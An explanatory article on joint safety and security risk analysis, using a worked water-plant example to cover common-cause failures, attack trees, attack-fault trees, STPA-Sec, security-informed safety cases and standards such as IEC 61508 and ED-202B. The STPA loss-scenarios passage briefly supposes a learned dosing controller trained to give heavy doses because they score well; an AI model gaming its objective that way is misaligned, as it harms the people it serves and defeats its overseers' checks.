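Engineers have a standard way to calculate how much protection a machine loses if its two safety devices can fail together.

Suppose the water plant installs two automatic shut-offs after the dosing pump. Each has its own chlorine sensor and closes its own valve if the reading is too high, so an overdose reaches the town only if both fail. The plant's numbers below are illustrative.

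### Fault trees and shared causes

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and breaks it down into the failures that could produce it. Gates connect each event to the ones below it. An AND gate requires all of the lower events to happen, while an OR gate requires only one. Rausand (2005) traces the method to 1962, when Bell Telephone Laboratories used it to analyse the safety of the launch controls for the Minuteman missile.

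The plant's tree might look like this:

- **Over-chlorinated water reaches the town** (AND)
  - The pump overdoses the water (OR)
    - Unit mistake in the program
    - Typing slip by the operator
    - Algae on the probe
  - Both shut-offs fail (OR)
    - Shut-off A and shut-off B fail separately (AND)
    - One cause disables both

Engineers then look for the minimal cut sets, which *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* defines as the minimal combinations of basic failures that produce the top event. The plant has six, because each of the three causes of an overdose can combine either with separate failures of A and B or with one cause that disables both. This list is useful even before anyone has estimated a probability. For instance, if a cut set contains only one event, that event alone can cause the harm.

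Suppose each shut-off fails once in every 100 demands (occasions when the plant needs it to work). If the failures are independent, both fail on the same demand with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000 demands.

They are unlikely to be fully independent. One technician may have calibrated both sensors wrongly, or both valves may depend on the same power supply. Suppose 5 per cent of each shut-off's failures come from a cause that disables the other as well:

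shared failures: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

separate failures: (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00009

total: about 0.00059, or 5.9 in 10,000

Because the two shut-offs share 5 per cent of their failures, a double failure is almost six times as likely, and shared causes account for about 85 per cent of double failures. Adding a third identical shut-off would help very little. If the shared causes disable all three, the probability of total failure falls only from 5.9 to 5.0 in 10,000. Replacing one of the two with a different design, so that they share only 1 per cent of their failures, would cut it to about 2 in 10,000. However, the shared percentage is usually a judgement, and the result is nearly proportional to it. At 10 per cent, the probability for the original pair would be 10.8 in 10,000.

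If the plant overdoses the water once in ten years, 5.9 double failures in 10,000 demands mean 5.9 accidents in 100,000 years.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes a calculation that gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success. The result discouraged NASA from doing more such calculations until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the meantime, it relied on FMEA and other methods that do not produce an overall probability.

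### Adding an attacker

An analyst could add sabotage to the tree as a fourth cause of overdose. Suppose an attacker causes an overdose once in 1,000 years. There are then 101 demands on the shut-offs in 1,000 years instead of 100. The expected number of accidents in 100,000 years rises from 5.90 to 5.96, an increase so small that sabotage seems hardly worth worrying about.

The mistake is to assume that the shut-offs fail only by chance even during an attack. Someone who wants to poison the water has a reason to disable them first, and the Triton attackers targeted a plant's safety controllers. If the attacker both causes the overdose and disables the shut-offs, every successful attack reaches the town, which gives 100 events in 100,000 years. Attacks then outnumber accidents by about 17 to 1. In the fault tree, this attack is a cut set with a single event.

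The ratio depends almost entirely on the assumed rate of successful attacks.

| Assumed rate of successful attacks | Attacks in 100,000 years | Accidents in 100,000 years | Attacks as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100 years** | 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.4% |
| **1 in 1,000 years** | 100 | 5.9 | 94% |
| **1 in 10,000 years** | 10 | 5.9 | 63% |
| **1 in 100,000 years** | 1 | 5.9 | 14% |
| **1 in 1 million years** | 0.1 | 5.9 | 1.7% |

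The assumed rate of successful attacks can change what the plant should buy. Replacing one shut-off with one of a different design prevents about four accidents in 100,000 years. If attacks succeed once in a million years, this cuts the total by 65 per cent. If they succeed once in 1,000 years, and the attacker can disable the new design as easily as the old one, it cuts the total by less than 4 per cent. In that case, the plant would do better to spend the money on keeping attackers away from the shut-offs.

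### Why the attack rate is hard to estimate

The plant's own history is too short to show which row of the table is right. By the 3/p rule, 30 years without a successful attack supports only the claim that such attacks happen less than once every ten years on average. Pooling the histories of 1,000 similar plants with the same record would give 30,000 years, enough to support a claim of less than once every 10,000 years if attacks on different plants were independent and the rate stayed the same.

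Neither condition is safe to assume. An attacker who works out how to defeat one plant's shut-offs can use the method on every plant with the same equipment, or publish it. A thousand plants with no past incidents could all become vulnerable in the same week. The rate also depends on the defences, because attackers adapt to them.

American regulators have declined to put a number on the risk of sabotage. In the 1980s a citizens' group, Limerick Ecology Action, challenged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for leaving sabotage out of the environmental assessment for a nuclear power station. The NRC argued that estimating the risk was beyond the state of the art. In 1989 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, found it reasonable for the NRC to conclude that existing techniques offered no meaningful basis for measuring the risk, according to ELR's case summary, *Limerick Ecology Action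 v. NRC*. The same judgment ordered the NRC to reconsider design changes that might limit severe accidents, so the court was not simply deferring to the regulator. The NRC's 1986 safety goals for reactors do not address sabotage either, according to an NRC paper on updating them.

Leaving out a number nobody can estimate is honest, but readers may then mistake the remaining number for the whole risk. If the water plant reports 5.9 accidents in 100,000 years and mentions sabotage only in a footnote, a councillor who compares that figure with the cost of a new shut-off is in effect assuming an attack rate of zero.

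### Attack trees

Security analysts have their own tree, the attack tree, in which the top event is the attacker's goal and the branches are ways to achieve it. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) argued that "security" means little until someone specifies from whom and for how long. An attack tree lets an analyst specify this without estimating how often anybody will attack, because its numbers can represent what an attack would cost.

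Suppose the attacker has to take control of the pump and disable both shut-offs. He could take control of the pump by tricking an engineer into revealing a password (£2,000), bribing a contractor (£4,000) or finding a new software flaw (£50,000). He could disable the shut-offs over the plant's network (£3,000) or by breaking into the building (£15,000). The cheapest attack is to trick the engineer and disable the shut-offs over the network, which costs £5,000 in total.

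The gates work differently for costs than for probabilities:

| Gate | Probability of a fault | Cost to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **AND** | Multiply the probabilities, if the events are independent | Add the costs |
| **OR** | Slightly less than the sum of the probabilities, if they are small | Take the lowest cost |

The bottom row matters most to a defender. If three accidental causes of overdose are equally common, eliminating one removes a third of the overdoses. Eliminating one of an attacker's three routes may achieve much less, because he can take the next cheapest. If the plant makes its passwords impossible to steal, he bribes the contractor instead, and the cost of the attack rises only from £5,000 to £7,000. If the plant disconnects the shut-offs from the network, he has to break into the building, which raises the cost to £17,000.

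These costs vary by attacker. The dismissed contractor's first step costs nothing if his password still works. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a section of a book on securing servers, bases its estimates on an attacker who has to hire other people, and suggests that time may be a better measure for someone who can do the work himself. It recommends drawing a separate tree for each realistic type of attacker, which is practical because the trees are quick to make.

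ISO/SAE 21434, the road-vehicle standard on attacks, has assessors rate the feasibility of an attack as high, medium, low or very low, rather than use probabilities or prices. One method it allows bases the rating on how long the attack would take and what expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it would need. An assessor using this method on the water plant would probably rate the same attack as more feasible for the contractor than for a stranger. Assessors then combine the feasibility rating with the severity of the harm to get a level of risk.

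A feasibility rating requires less guesswork than an attack rate, but it does not account for motive. Thousands of people could easily throw a brick through the plant's window, but hardly any ever will. A rating such as "low" also can't be added to a numerical rate such as 5.9 accidents in 100,000 years. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) describes an earlier method by Steiner and Liggesmeyer that gives each cut set a probability for its faults and a low, medium or high rating for its attacks. An engineer can then rank the cut sets on either measure, but still has to decide how to weigh a likely fault against an easy attack.

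### The dispute over attack probabilities

Some researchers think an attack probability is good enough to go into a fault tree. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nai Fovino and colleagues, who concluded that one can calculate the probability of an attacker reaching a goal exactly as in a fault tree. The arithmetic is correct, and the dispute is about where the probabilities come from.

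Pekaric and colleagues take theirs from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a public service that estimates how likely it is that somebody will exploit a known software vulnerability. They treat the score as the probability of a successful attack within 30 days and convert it to a rate:

rate = −ln(1 − score) ÷ 30 days

A vulnerability with a score of 10 per cent therefore takes about 285 days on average to be successfully attacked, and has a 72 per cent chance of being successfully attacked within a year. The formula assumes that the danger stays constant. Pekaric and colleagues acknowledge that real scores rise and fall, for example when a software maker releases a fix or attackers lose interest.

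A more serious problem is that EPSS estimates the chance that anyone, anywhere, will exploit a vulnerability, while the calculation needs the chance that someone will exploit it at the water plant. EPSS also scores only reported vulnerabilities, so the contractor's planted code would have no score. An expert at a workshop on the method was sceptical of the calculated figures for a similar reason, since many successful attacks go unrecorded.

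*Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) calculates joint and conditional failure probabilities for connected and automated vehicles. It uses a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions while allowing for dependence between them. This improves on assuming independence, but the calculation still needs the probability of a security failure, and better mathematics cannot supply the missing data for that.

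Opponents argue that no single probability can describe both random failures and attackers who adapt. Pekaric and colleagues accept that the question remains open. They respond by using the results only to compare versions of the same system, so a fall in the average time to failure is a warning even if nobody trusts the exact figure.

This is reasonable when both versions contain the same sort of error. If the plant is choosing between two releases of its control software, and EPSS overstates the danger of each about equally, the comparison may still be valid. A comparison between a better lock and a better chlorine sensor is much less reliable. The sensor protects against faults, so an error in the attack rate affects only the estimate for the lock.

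A plant's managers can often make a decision without estimating exactly how often attacks succeed, by working out the rate at which their decision would change. In the earlier table, attacks and accidents are equally common if attacks succeed about once in 17,000 years. A manager who could not defend any particular rate might still be confident that attacks on a badly protected plant would succeed more often than that. If she is not, she at least knows that the attack rate is the estimate to spend money on improving.

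### Faults happen and attackers choose

An attack-fault tree puts accidental failures and attack steps in one diagram. In Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's introductory example, a bank robber needs the alarm off and the vault open. He can hack the alarm and crack the vault, but a power cut may also disable the alarm, and someone may forget to close the vault. A patient robber can wait for one of these accidents and then do only the other step himself.

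A fixed attack probability cannot represent this patience, because the robber decides based on what has already failed. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg therefore gives each accidental failure a probability and each attack step a cost. He treats the whole tree as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which some steps happen by chance and someone chooses the others.

His main worked example is easy to adapt to the water plant. Suppose the plant has two dosing pumps, each with a limiter that prevents an overdose, and each limiter has a 50 per cent chance of being broken. Taking over a pump costs the attacker 10 units. The attack succeeds if the attacker takes over at least one pump whose limiter is broken.

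| What the attacker knows | What he does | Highest possible cost | Average cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing about the limiters** | Leaves both pumps alone | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| **Nothing about the limiters** | Takes over one pump | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| **Nothing about the limiters** | Takes over both pumps | 20 | 20 | 75% |
| **Which limiters are broken** | Takes over one pump with a broken limiter, if there is one | 10 | 7.5 | 75% |

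There is a 75 per cent chance that at least one limiter is broken. An attacker who cannot tell whether the limiters work must spend 20 units attacking both pumps to get that full chance of success. One who can tell attacks a single pump, and spends nothing when both limiters work, so the same chance of success costs him 7.5 units on average. The plant's maintenance log is therefore worth protecting because it could show an attacker which limiters are broken, even though it cannot itself be used to poison the water.

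An attacker with a fixed budget who plans a single attack cares about the highest possible cost, while a criminal group that attacks many similar plants cares more about the average cost. In both cases, a rational attacker rejects a strategy if another is cheaper and at least as likely to succeed, or more likely to succeed and no more expensive. The remaining strategies form a Pareto front.

Finding them is laborious by hand. Even in this small example there are four possible combinations of working and broken limiters, and four possible responses to each, which makes 4⁴ = 256 strategies. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's method converts the tree into a diagram that takes one event at a time, in an order that respects what the attacker knows when he decides. It then works backwards from the outcomes:

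1. At a choice, it compares leaving the step out with taking it and paying its cost.
2. At a chance event, it averages the probabilities of success, weighted by how likely each result is. It keeps the larger cost if the analyst wants the highest possible cost, or averages the costs if the analyst wants the average.
3. After each event, it discards every option that another option beats.

The method assumes that faults are independent, so an analyst has to add any shared cause, such as the failure of a common power supply, as a separate event. It also assumes that a step succeeds once the attacker has paid for it. If a step might fail, the analyst can add a chance event whose outcome the attacker cannot know in advance.

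Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg tried the method on a tree for an oil pipeline. The pipeline could leak through a cyberattack combined with a pipe failure, or if a pipe failed and then the protection system failed. He measured the attacker's effort as the expected time the attack would take, and assumed that an attacker the operator detected would try again 30 days later.

| Attacker's highest cost in time units | Probability of a leak |
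|---|---|
| **0** | 0.21% |
| **346** | 0.40% |
| **541** | 5.4% |
| **546** | 100% |

An attacker who spends 346 units gains very little, because the attack works only if a particular component also fails by chance. An attacker who can spend 541 units has good reason to spend 5 more. The pipeline's operator can conclude that an attacker with a budget below 541 units can barely raise the risk above the existing risk of an accident.

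The 100 per cent probability of a leak applies only if somebody decides to spend 546 units, and the analysis includes no estimate of how many people would. An operator who wanted to add attacks to the 0.21 per cent risk of an accident would have to estimate the attack rate, which the method had avoided. Faults and attacks can therefore share one tree and one calculation, but the result is a list of costs and probabilities instead of a single risk.

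The pipeline figures are not evidence about real pipelines. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg adapted the tree from one in a 2017 paper, which was itself adapted from an earlier model, and converted the tree's failure rates to probabilities over one year. The method was fast in this example, taking 80 milliseconds to analyse the diagram produced from the 50-node tree. Larger trees may take far longer, because no known method solves every case of this problem efficiently.

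### Defences, queries and tools

Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Querying Fault and Attack Trees*, worked on a water network much like the one in the running example. They took a published fault tree for water quality and replaced its single event labelled "Threat" with an attack tree. In this tree, the attacker collects information, steals a user's credentials, gains access through a malicious link or USB device, and changes the chemicals in the water.

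They provide a language for querying such a tree. An engineer can ask, for example, whether any attack costing at most 30 units would raise the probability of a water quality failure to at least 12 per cent (both limits are illustrative). They cite news reports that someone had hacked a water treatment plant in Florida as a sign that the scenario is realistic, but they do not test the tree against that case. The cause of the Florida incident was later disputed, which is another difficulty for anyone trying to count attacks.

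In *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, Soltani, Diale and colleagues (2025) added defences to the tree. They used a gate that stops an event from spreading upwards while a defence is working. The defence can itself fail, so adding one may eliminate a cut set or only make it larger. In their introductory example, one defence removes three of the four cut sets, and another adds the failure of an extra component to the fourth.

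They applied the method to the Argentine company Ascentio Technologies' cloud service, which lets satellite operators send commands and receive data. Their table lists 22 cut sets, ten of them with only one event. Six of the 22, including human error, malware and an attack by an insider, have no effective defence. One defence works by itself against an accidental software bug. It also works against an attack through the software supply chain when combined with a tool that scans the outside software a program depends on. A safety team and a security team working separately might each decide this defence was too expensive for the one problem they knew it solved.

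Soltani and colleagues did not have probabilities for the satellite service, so their cut sets show which defences are missing but not which are most urgently needed. They used real cloud failures to help build the tree, which makes it more realistic, but the same failures cannot be used to test whether the tree would have predicted them.

*Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) extended the query language to cover defences. It applied the language to the satellite service and to Gridshield, a system that reduces the charging power of electric cars before they overload the local grid. An engineer could ask whether two human errors are always enough to corrupt the data received from a satellite, even with every defence switched on. If so, buying more of the same defences will not help. The queries give only qualitative answers, and the software to run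 them did not yet exist.

Pekaric and colleagues built a working tool that updates an attack-fault tree while the system is running. A safety expert draws the fault tree by hand. The tool then identifies the software on the machine, looks up its known vulnerabilities and attaches the matching attacks to the tree. On a laboratory drone, it found 77 vulnerabilities relevant to the hazards under study. Its largest tree, for the danger of injuring someone, had 1,845 nodes. A complete run took about 15 minutes, most of it spent searching the vulnerability database and identifying installed software.

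The tool's main advantage over a hand-drawn tree is that the risk estimate can change when somebody reports a new vulnerability. Its main weakness is that it adds no attacks for vulnerabilities nobody has reported. An expert can add other attacks by hand, but one workshop participant doubted that this would help much, given how much work it takes.

The seven experts at the workshop were all researchers, and most knew more about safety than security. Six rated the overall approach relevant or very relevant. Six were neutral on whether it was applicable, but they answered before hearing how the tool combines the two kinds of tree. The experts saw presentations but did not use the tool, so their ratings are weak evidence that it would work in practice.

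None of these studies checked its results against a record of real incidents. The probabilities would be difficult to test because successful attacks on any one kind of plant are so rare, but researchers could test the cut sets more easily. They could reconstruct the design of the Saudi petrochemical plant as it was before the Triton attack and give it to analysts who had never heard of the case. If the analysts' cut sets did not include an intruder reaching the safety controllers through the network, their calculation would be wrong whatever attack rate they used.

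## Does a safety analysis need to know whether harm was intended?

The water plant's managers could not calculate a single figure for the risk of an overdose, because nobody knew how often attacks would succeed. They could still decide what to protect. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, propose that analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and the system states that lead to them, and consider attackers later. In their view, a threat is only the immediate cause of a loss, because it exploits a vulnerable state that the system's structure had already allowed.

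This order has a practical advantage because the plant controls its own design but knows little about who might attack it. A plant that prepares for foreign hackers may overlook a dismissed contractor whose password still works. Supporters of this approach often cite Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. The dangerous state was a centrifuge spinning too fast, and a mechanical speed limiter could have prevented it whether the cause was an attacker's code or a programmer's mistake.

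### STPA at the water plant

Leveson's method for this kind of analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even if every part works.

**1. Losses and hazards.** For a chemical reactor, Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* lists deaths from toxic exposure as a loss and the release of the toxic chemical as a hazard. The reactor's designers can prevent a release, but they can't control who is nearby. At the water plant, the losses are people falling ill and the town running out of water. The hazards are water leaving the plant with too much chlorine, water leaving with too little to kill bacteria, and no water leaving at all.

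**2. The control structure.** The dosing program sends commands to the pump, the pump changes the water, and the probe reports the chlorine level to the program. The program also keeps a process model, which is its stored estimate of the water's chlorine level and flow rate. The operator controls the program through her screen, and the plant's managers control her work through procedures and staffing, so they go in the diagram too.

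**3. Unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command in turn and considers four ways it could lead to a hazard. For the command to raise the dose, the results might be:

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Given when it should not be** | The program raises the dose when the water already has enough chlorine | Too much chlorine |
| **Not given when needed** | Contaminated water arrives and the dose stays the same | Too little chlorine |
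| **Given at the wrong time** | The program raises the dose after the contaminated water has left | Too little chlorine |
| **Continued too long or stopped too soon** | The higher dose continues after the contamination has cleared | Too much chlorine |

**4. Loss scenarios.** The analyst now looks for reasons each of these might happen. The program might raise the dose unnecessarily because algae on the probe makes the process model show too little chlorine, or because a unit mistake makes the program overestimate the flow. The operator might have typed 20, or a learned controller might have been trained to give heavy doses because they score well. The analyst also considers safe commands that the equipment carries out incorrectly, such as a correct dose sent to a pump that is stuck at full speed.

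An engineer using FMEA, which goes through a system part by part, will find the algae only by thinking of it as a way for the probe to fail. STPA prompts the analyst to consider how the program could get a wrong estimate of the chlorine, which leads more directly to the probe. But somebody on the team still has to know that algae grows on the probe. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal version of STPA's fourth step, partly because new practitioners can get stuck on it and reviewers need a way to spot gaps.

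### What STPA-Sec adds

STPA-Sec, Young and Leveson's security version of STPA, leaves the first three steps almost unchanged and adds deliberate causes in the fourth. The analyst considers whether someone could forge, alter, block or delay each signal in the control loop. The right-hand column below lists the deliberate causes this adds for an overdose.

| Point in the loop | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
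|---|---|---|
| **Probe** | Algae causes a low reading | An attacker sends false low readings |
| **Link from the probe** | Interference delays new readings, so the program uses an old one | An attacker blocks new readings |
| **Dosing program** | A programmer confuses two units | A contractor plants code |
| **Operator's screen** | The operator types 20 for 2.0 | Someone uses her password to enter 20 |
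| **Link to the pump** | A stuck relay keeps the pump at full speed | An attacker changes the command |

A mechanical stop on the pump protects the town against all ten causes. For this control, the analyst can ignore intent.

Other controls work only against accidents. Suppose the probe sends a 16-bit checksum with each reading. The checksum is a number calculated from the reading, and the program uses it to detect corrupted data. Random corruption will produce a matching checksum about once in 65,536 cases. An attacker who knows the formula can calculate the right checksum for a false reading, and the program will accept it every time. If the calculation also uses a secret key, the program can reject both corrupted and forged readings, as long as the attacker does not have the key. The plant must then manage the key, because an expired one could make the program reject genuine readings.

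An analyst can identify an unsafe action without considering intent, but needs to know whether an attack is possible before choosing between a plain checksum and one with a key.

### The missing attacker

Altawairqi and Maarek (2019), in *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, object that STPA-Sec does not treat deliberate scenarios separately, although these are central to security. The plausibility of such a scenario depends on the attacker's aims and abilities and on which parts of the system the attacker can reach. An analyst can write "an attacker sends false low readings" without knowing who could do this or how.

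They add an attack-defence tree, an attack tree that also shows countermeasures, with three levels. The top level contains the attacker's intentions, such as making people ill. The middle level connects each intention to a part of the STPA control loop that the attacker could exploit, for instance by falsifying the probe's readings. The bottom level contains concrete steps, such as logging in to the probe with its factory password. The analyst can also attach a profile of the attacker, from an amateur using other people's tools to an expert who builds their own.

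Profiles save time by ruling out attacks that a given attacker could not carry out. They also bring back some of the guesswork that Young and Leveson wanted to postpone, because a plant that profiles only outsiders may miss the contractor again. Altawairqi and Maarek recognise this risk and recommend keeping wider profiles open. A badly chosen profile should do less damage at this stage than at the start, because the unsafe actions have already been listed.

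They demonstrate the method on a German steel mill where attackers got into the network with a phishing email and prevented a proper shutdown of the blast furnace. Their analysis lists ten unsafe actions in the control of the furnace's hot air and cooling water. One of these is failing to open the water valve when the hot-air valve closes, but the safety constraint derived from it forbids opening the water valve then. This is probably a writing error, but it shows that someone still needs to check the results after working through the steps.

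Altawairqi and Maarek describe another extension, STPA-SafeSec by Friedberg and colleagues, which adds the physical components to the control diagram and looks for conflicts between safety and security constraints. *SAFE and Secure* describes a hazard analysis that separates an error's immediate effect on a component from its cause, so a false low reading appears once in the analysis, whether algae or an attacker caused it.

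### Security-informed safety

A plant that already has a safety case can start from that instead. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) consider how security affects each claim in an existing case. The hazards stay the same, but a claim that was reasonable when accidental failure was the only danger may not hold if someone attacks the system.

Bloomfield and colleagues try their review method on an outline safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump. One claim in the case is that the supplier delivers a device equivalent to the one evaluated. An unnoticed software change could make this claim false by accident, or someone in the supply chain could make it false deliberately. The researchers also add claims, including that the device does not leak information useful to an attacker. They extend the review to the evidence itself, because a compromised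 testing tool could hide the faults it finds.

The same review would change the water plant's claim that its two automatic shut-offs are independent:

| | Before considering attackers | After considering attackers |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | The shut-offs rarely fail together | They rarely fail together, and no single person or break-in can disable both |
| **Argument** | They have separate sensors, valves and power supplies | They also have separate passwords, network connections and maintenance staff |
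| **Evidence** | Calibration and failure records | Those records, a list of who can alter each shut-off, and the results of a test break-in |

Two shut-offs from different manufacturers may have no mechanical weakness in common but still share an administrator's password. The plant's estimate of 5.9 double failures in 10,000 demands does not cover failures caused by someone who has that password. Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016), in a later article also called *Security-Informed Safety*, warn that security is likely to challenge the independence of safety barriers in general, and the Triton attack showed why.

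Ten years without a double failure strengthens the original claim much more than the new one, because attackers learn new methods. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this could affect how long equipment should stay in service. For example, a plant might have to replace a shut-off that still works.

It is also difficult to decide when a shut-off is secure enough. British safety law generally requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing a risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. Bloomfield and colleagues expect it to be difficult to show that security risks meet this test. Menon and Vidalis explain that security law instead requires operators of essential services to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and gives each organisation more freedom to decide how much risk to accept. A shut-off could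 therefore meet one of these standards but not the other.

Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a significant part of a safety case will need to address security explicitly. They base this on an outline rather than a full case for a real device, so the conclusion is better evidence of where to look than of how much work a company should expect.

### What the standards require

IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels, requires engineers to consider attackers. Under clause 7.4.2.3 of the 2010 edition, they must identify hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find such an action reasonably foreseeable, they should analyse the security threats. If they identify threats, they should also analyse the system's vulnerabilities and specify security requirements, under clause 7.5.2.2.

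Standards use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, so a company has to consider malicious acts when it looks for hazards, but the standard only recommends the two further analyses. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* notes that IEC 61508 also does not require any specific protective measure.

IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, is stricter than IEC 61508. It requires a security risk assessment of the safety system and a design that can withstand the risks identified. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* argues that even these requirements would not eliminate weaknesses that researchers had found at nuclear power stations, including unchanged factory passwords and staff charging their phones from control-room computers.

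In mid-2026 the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 was still current, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gave early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition. The third edition's draft scope, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, keeps the duty to consider malicious acts and extends it to every relevant stage of a system's life. It calls protective measures "essential" where an assessment has identified a reasonably foreseeable cybersecurity risk, but leaves the detailed security requirements to other standards, chiefly the IEC 62443 series.

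Aviation has a separate process for attacks. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 25* introduced a requirement to protect the systems and networks of large aircraft. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) accepts a 2014 specification, known as ED-202A in Europe and DO-326A in the United States, as one way to comply, though manufacturers may use another method if EASA accepts it. In August 2024 the FAA, the American aviation regulator, proposed rules that would require manufacturers to identify, assess and mitigate similar threats.

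In October 2024, EUROCAE, the European body that develops aviation equipment standards, replaced ED-202A with ED-202B, *Airworthiness Security Process Specification*. In July 2026, it published *Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards*, which answers manufacturers' questions about applying the specifications.

The specification defines the problem partly by intent, since it covers "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction". If a mechanic loads the wrong software by mistake, the danger belongs in the ordinary safety assessment, but if the mechanic loads the same software to cause a crash, it belongs in the security process. The aircraft behaves the same way in both cases, so the safety and security teams need to compare their results.

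### When safety and security conflict

Suppose the night operator sees the chlorine level rising and has to log in before she can stop the pump. The password keeps the contractor out, but it could lock her out too if she mistypes it in a hurry. IEC 61511 requires access protection on the interface that engineers use to change or bypass a safety system, but it recommends that a bypass not disable alarms or manual shutdown. Following the same principle, the plant could compromise by requiring a password to raise the dose or silence an alarm, but not to stop the pump.

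Anyone who reaches an open stop button can interrupt the town's water supply. Netkachova and Bloomfield note that many railways and power plants use systems that stop when something goes wrong, which makes them relatively easy for an attacker to shut down. They recommend planning for recovery as well as prevention. The water plant could put the button in a locked control room, with no remote version, and store enough treated water to supply the town while staff investigate.

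Security and safety teams also conflict over software updates. The security team wants to fix a known weakness before anyone exploits it, while the safety team wants to show that the fix has not introduced a new fault. Any change to the dosing program means repeating the plant's 30,000 failure-free tests, which takes about three weeks at one test a minute. Skipping the tests is risky too, as the faulty CrowdStrike update showed.

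Aviation deals with this through change impact analysis, which identifies what a modification could affect and therefore how much of the approval work the manufacturer must repeat. Improving this analysis was a main purpose of ED-202B. EUROCAE (2024) explained during the consultation that manufacturers needed better guidance on whether a change is minor or major, and on the minimum work required when a change introduces a security threat to an aircraft that regulators had approved without a security specification.

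The water plant could do something similar. It could immediately block the network connection that an attacker would need, then test the update on a spare controller before installing it. If the update changes only the login screen, and engineers can show that the dosing code is unchanged and isolated from it, they may not need to repeat all 30,000 dosing tests. Otherwise, the plant should keep the connection blocked until the tests are finished.

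General standards mostly leave such choices to the people doing the work. IEC's *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020), a specification for industrial control systems, includes conflict resolution in its requirements for risk assessment. *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, IEC's framework for coordinating safety and security, has a clause on trade-off analysis.

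### Is one joint analysis better than two?

A joint analysis should be good at finding such conflicts. If the safety and security teams share an STPA diagram, the new password appears both as a control against the contractor and as a reason the operator might stop the pump too late. If the teams work separately, each could write a sensible requirement and discover the contradiction only when someone tries to build the system. Netkachova and Bloomfield add that companies do not want to pay twice for assurance or redesign a system late in a project.

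The evidence that joint analysis works better in practice is thin. Supporters of STPA and its joint safety and security version say that about a hundred comparisons with existing methods have all favoured their approach. That total is hard to interpret without knowing who took part, which systems they analysed and how many real hazards each group found. It also doesn't show whether combining safety and security helps, because STPA could be better than FMEA at finding hazards even if the combination added nothing.

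The studies of joint methods described above also leave this question open. Altawairqi and Maarek worked through one example themselves, and Bloomfield and colleagues used an outline case. Neither group gave the same system to both a joint team and separate safety and security teams, so neither could count the hazards that one arrangement found and the other missed.

A fair experiment would give the same plant design to several joint teams and several pairs of separate teams, with equal numbers of specialists and equal time. Outside experts who did not know which lists came from joint teams would check the hazards on each list. They would also count contradictory requirements, since avoiding these is one of the main expected benefits of a joint analysis.

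Until someone runs such an experiment, companies can combine the stages where cooperation is most clearly useful. Malm, Berger and colleagues consider cooperation most necessary when teams identify risks and when they decide how to treat them (*Comparison of cybersecurity and functional safety risk assessments*, a report from the Finnish research centre VTT). At the water plant, both teams could agree on the unsafe actions and later review the proposed controls together. In between, the safety team could estimate how often probes fail while the security team works out who could forge the probes' readings.

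## How do investigators tell sabotage from error?

After a chemical overdose at a water plant, the manager has to decide whether to call the police, a programmer or both. Before anyone reads the log, she can check how often similar incidents turn out to be deliberate.

### How often each cause occurs

Telecom companies in the EU must report serious incidents to national regulators, who send summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) counts 188 incidents for that year. It also totals the user hours lost, which are the number of users affected by each incident multiplied by the hours it lasted.

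| Root cause | Incidents | Share of incidents | User hours lost | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System failure** | 113 | 60% | 548 million | 31% |
| **Human error** | 35 | 19% | 402 million | 23% |
| **Natural event** | 25 | 13% | 605 million | 35% |
| **Malicious action** | 15 | 8% | 184 million | 11% |

The number of user hours lost varies greatly from year to year. In 2023, system failures caused the loss of 3,439 million user hours, and natural events only 72 million. The share of incidents that are malicious is steadier, at 6 per cent over the period 2012 to 2024.

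These figures cover only incidents above a certain size, and 178 of the 188 were service outages, so an intruder who copied customers' messages would probably not appear in them. Few of the malicious actions in 2024 resembled the contractor's planted code, since the leading causes were cut cables, arson and cable theft. The labels also depend on somebody's diagnosis, so sabotage that a company mistook for broken equipment counts as a system failure.

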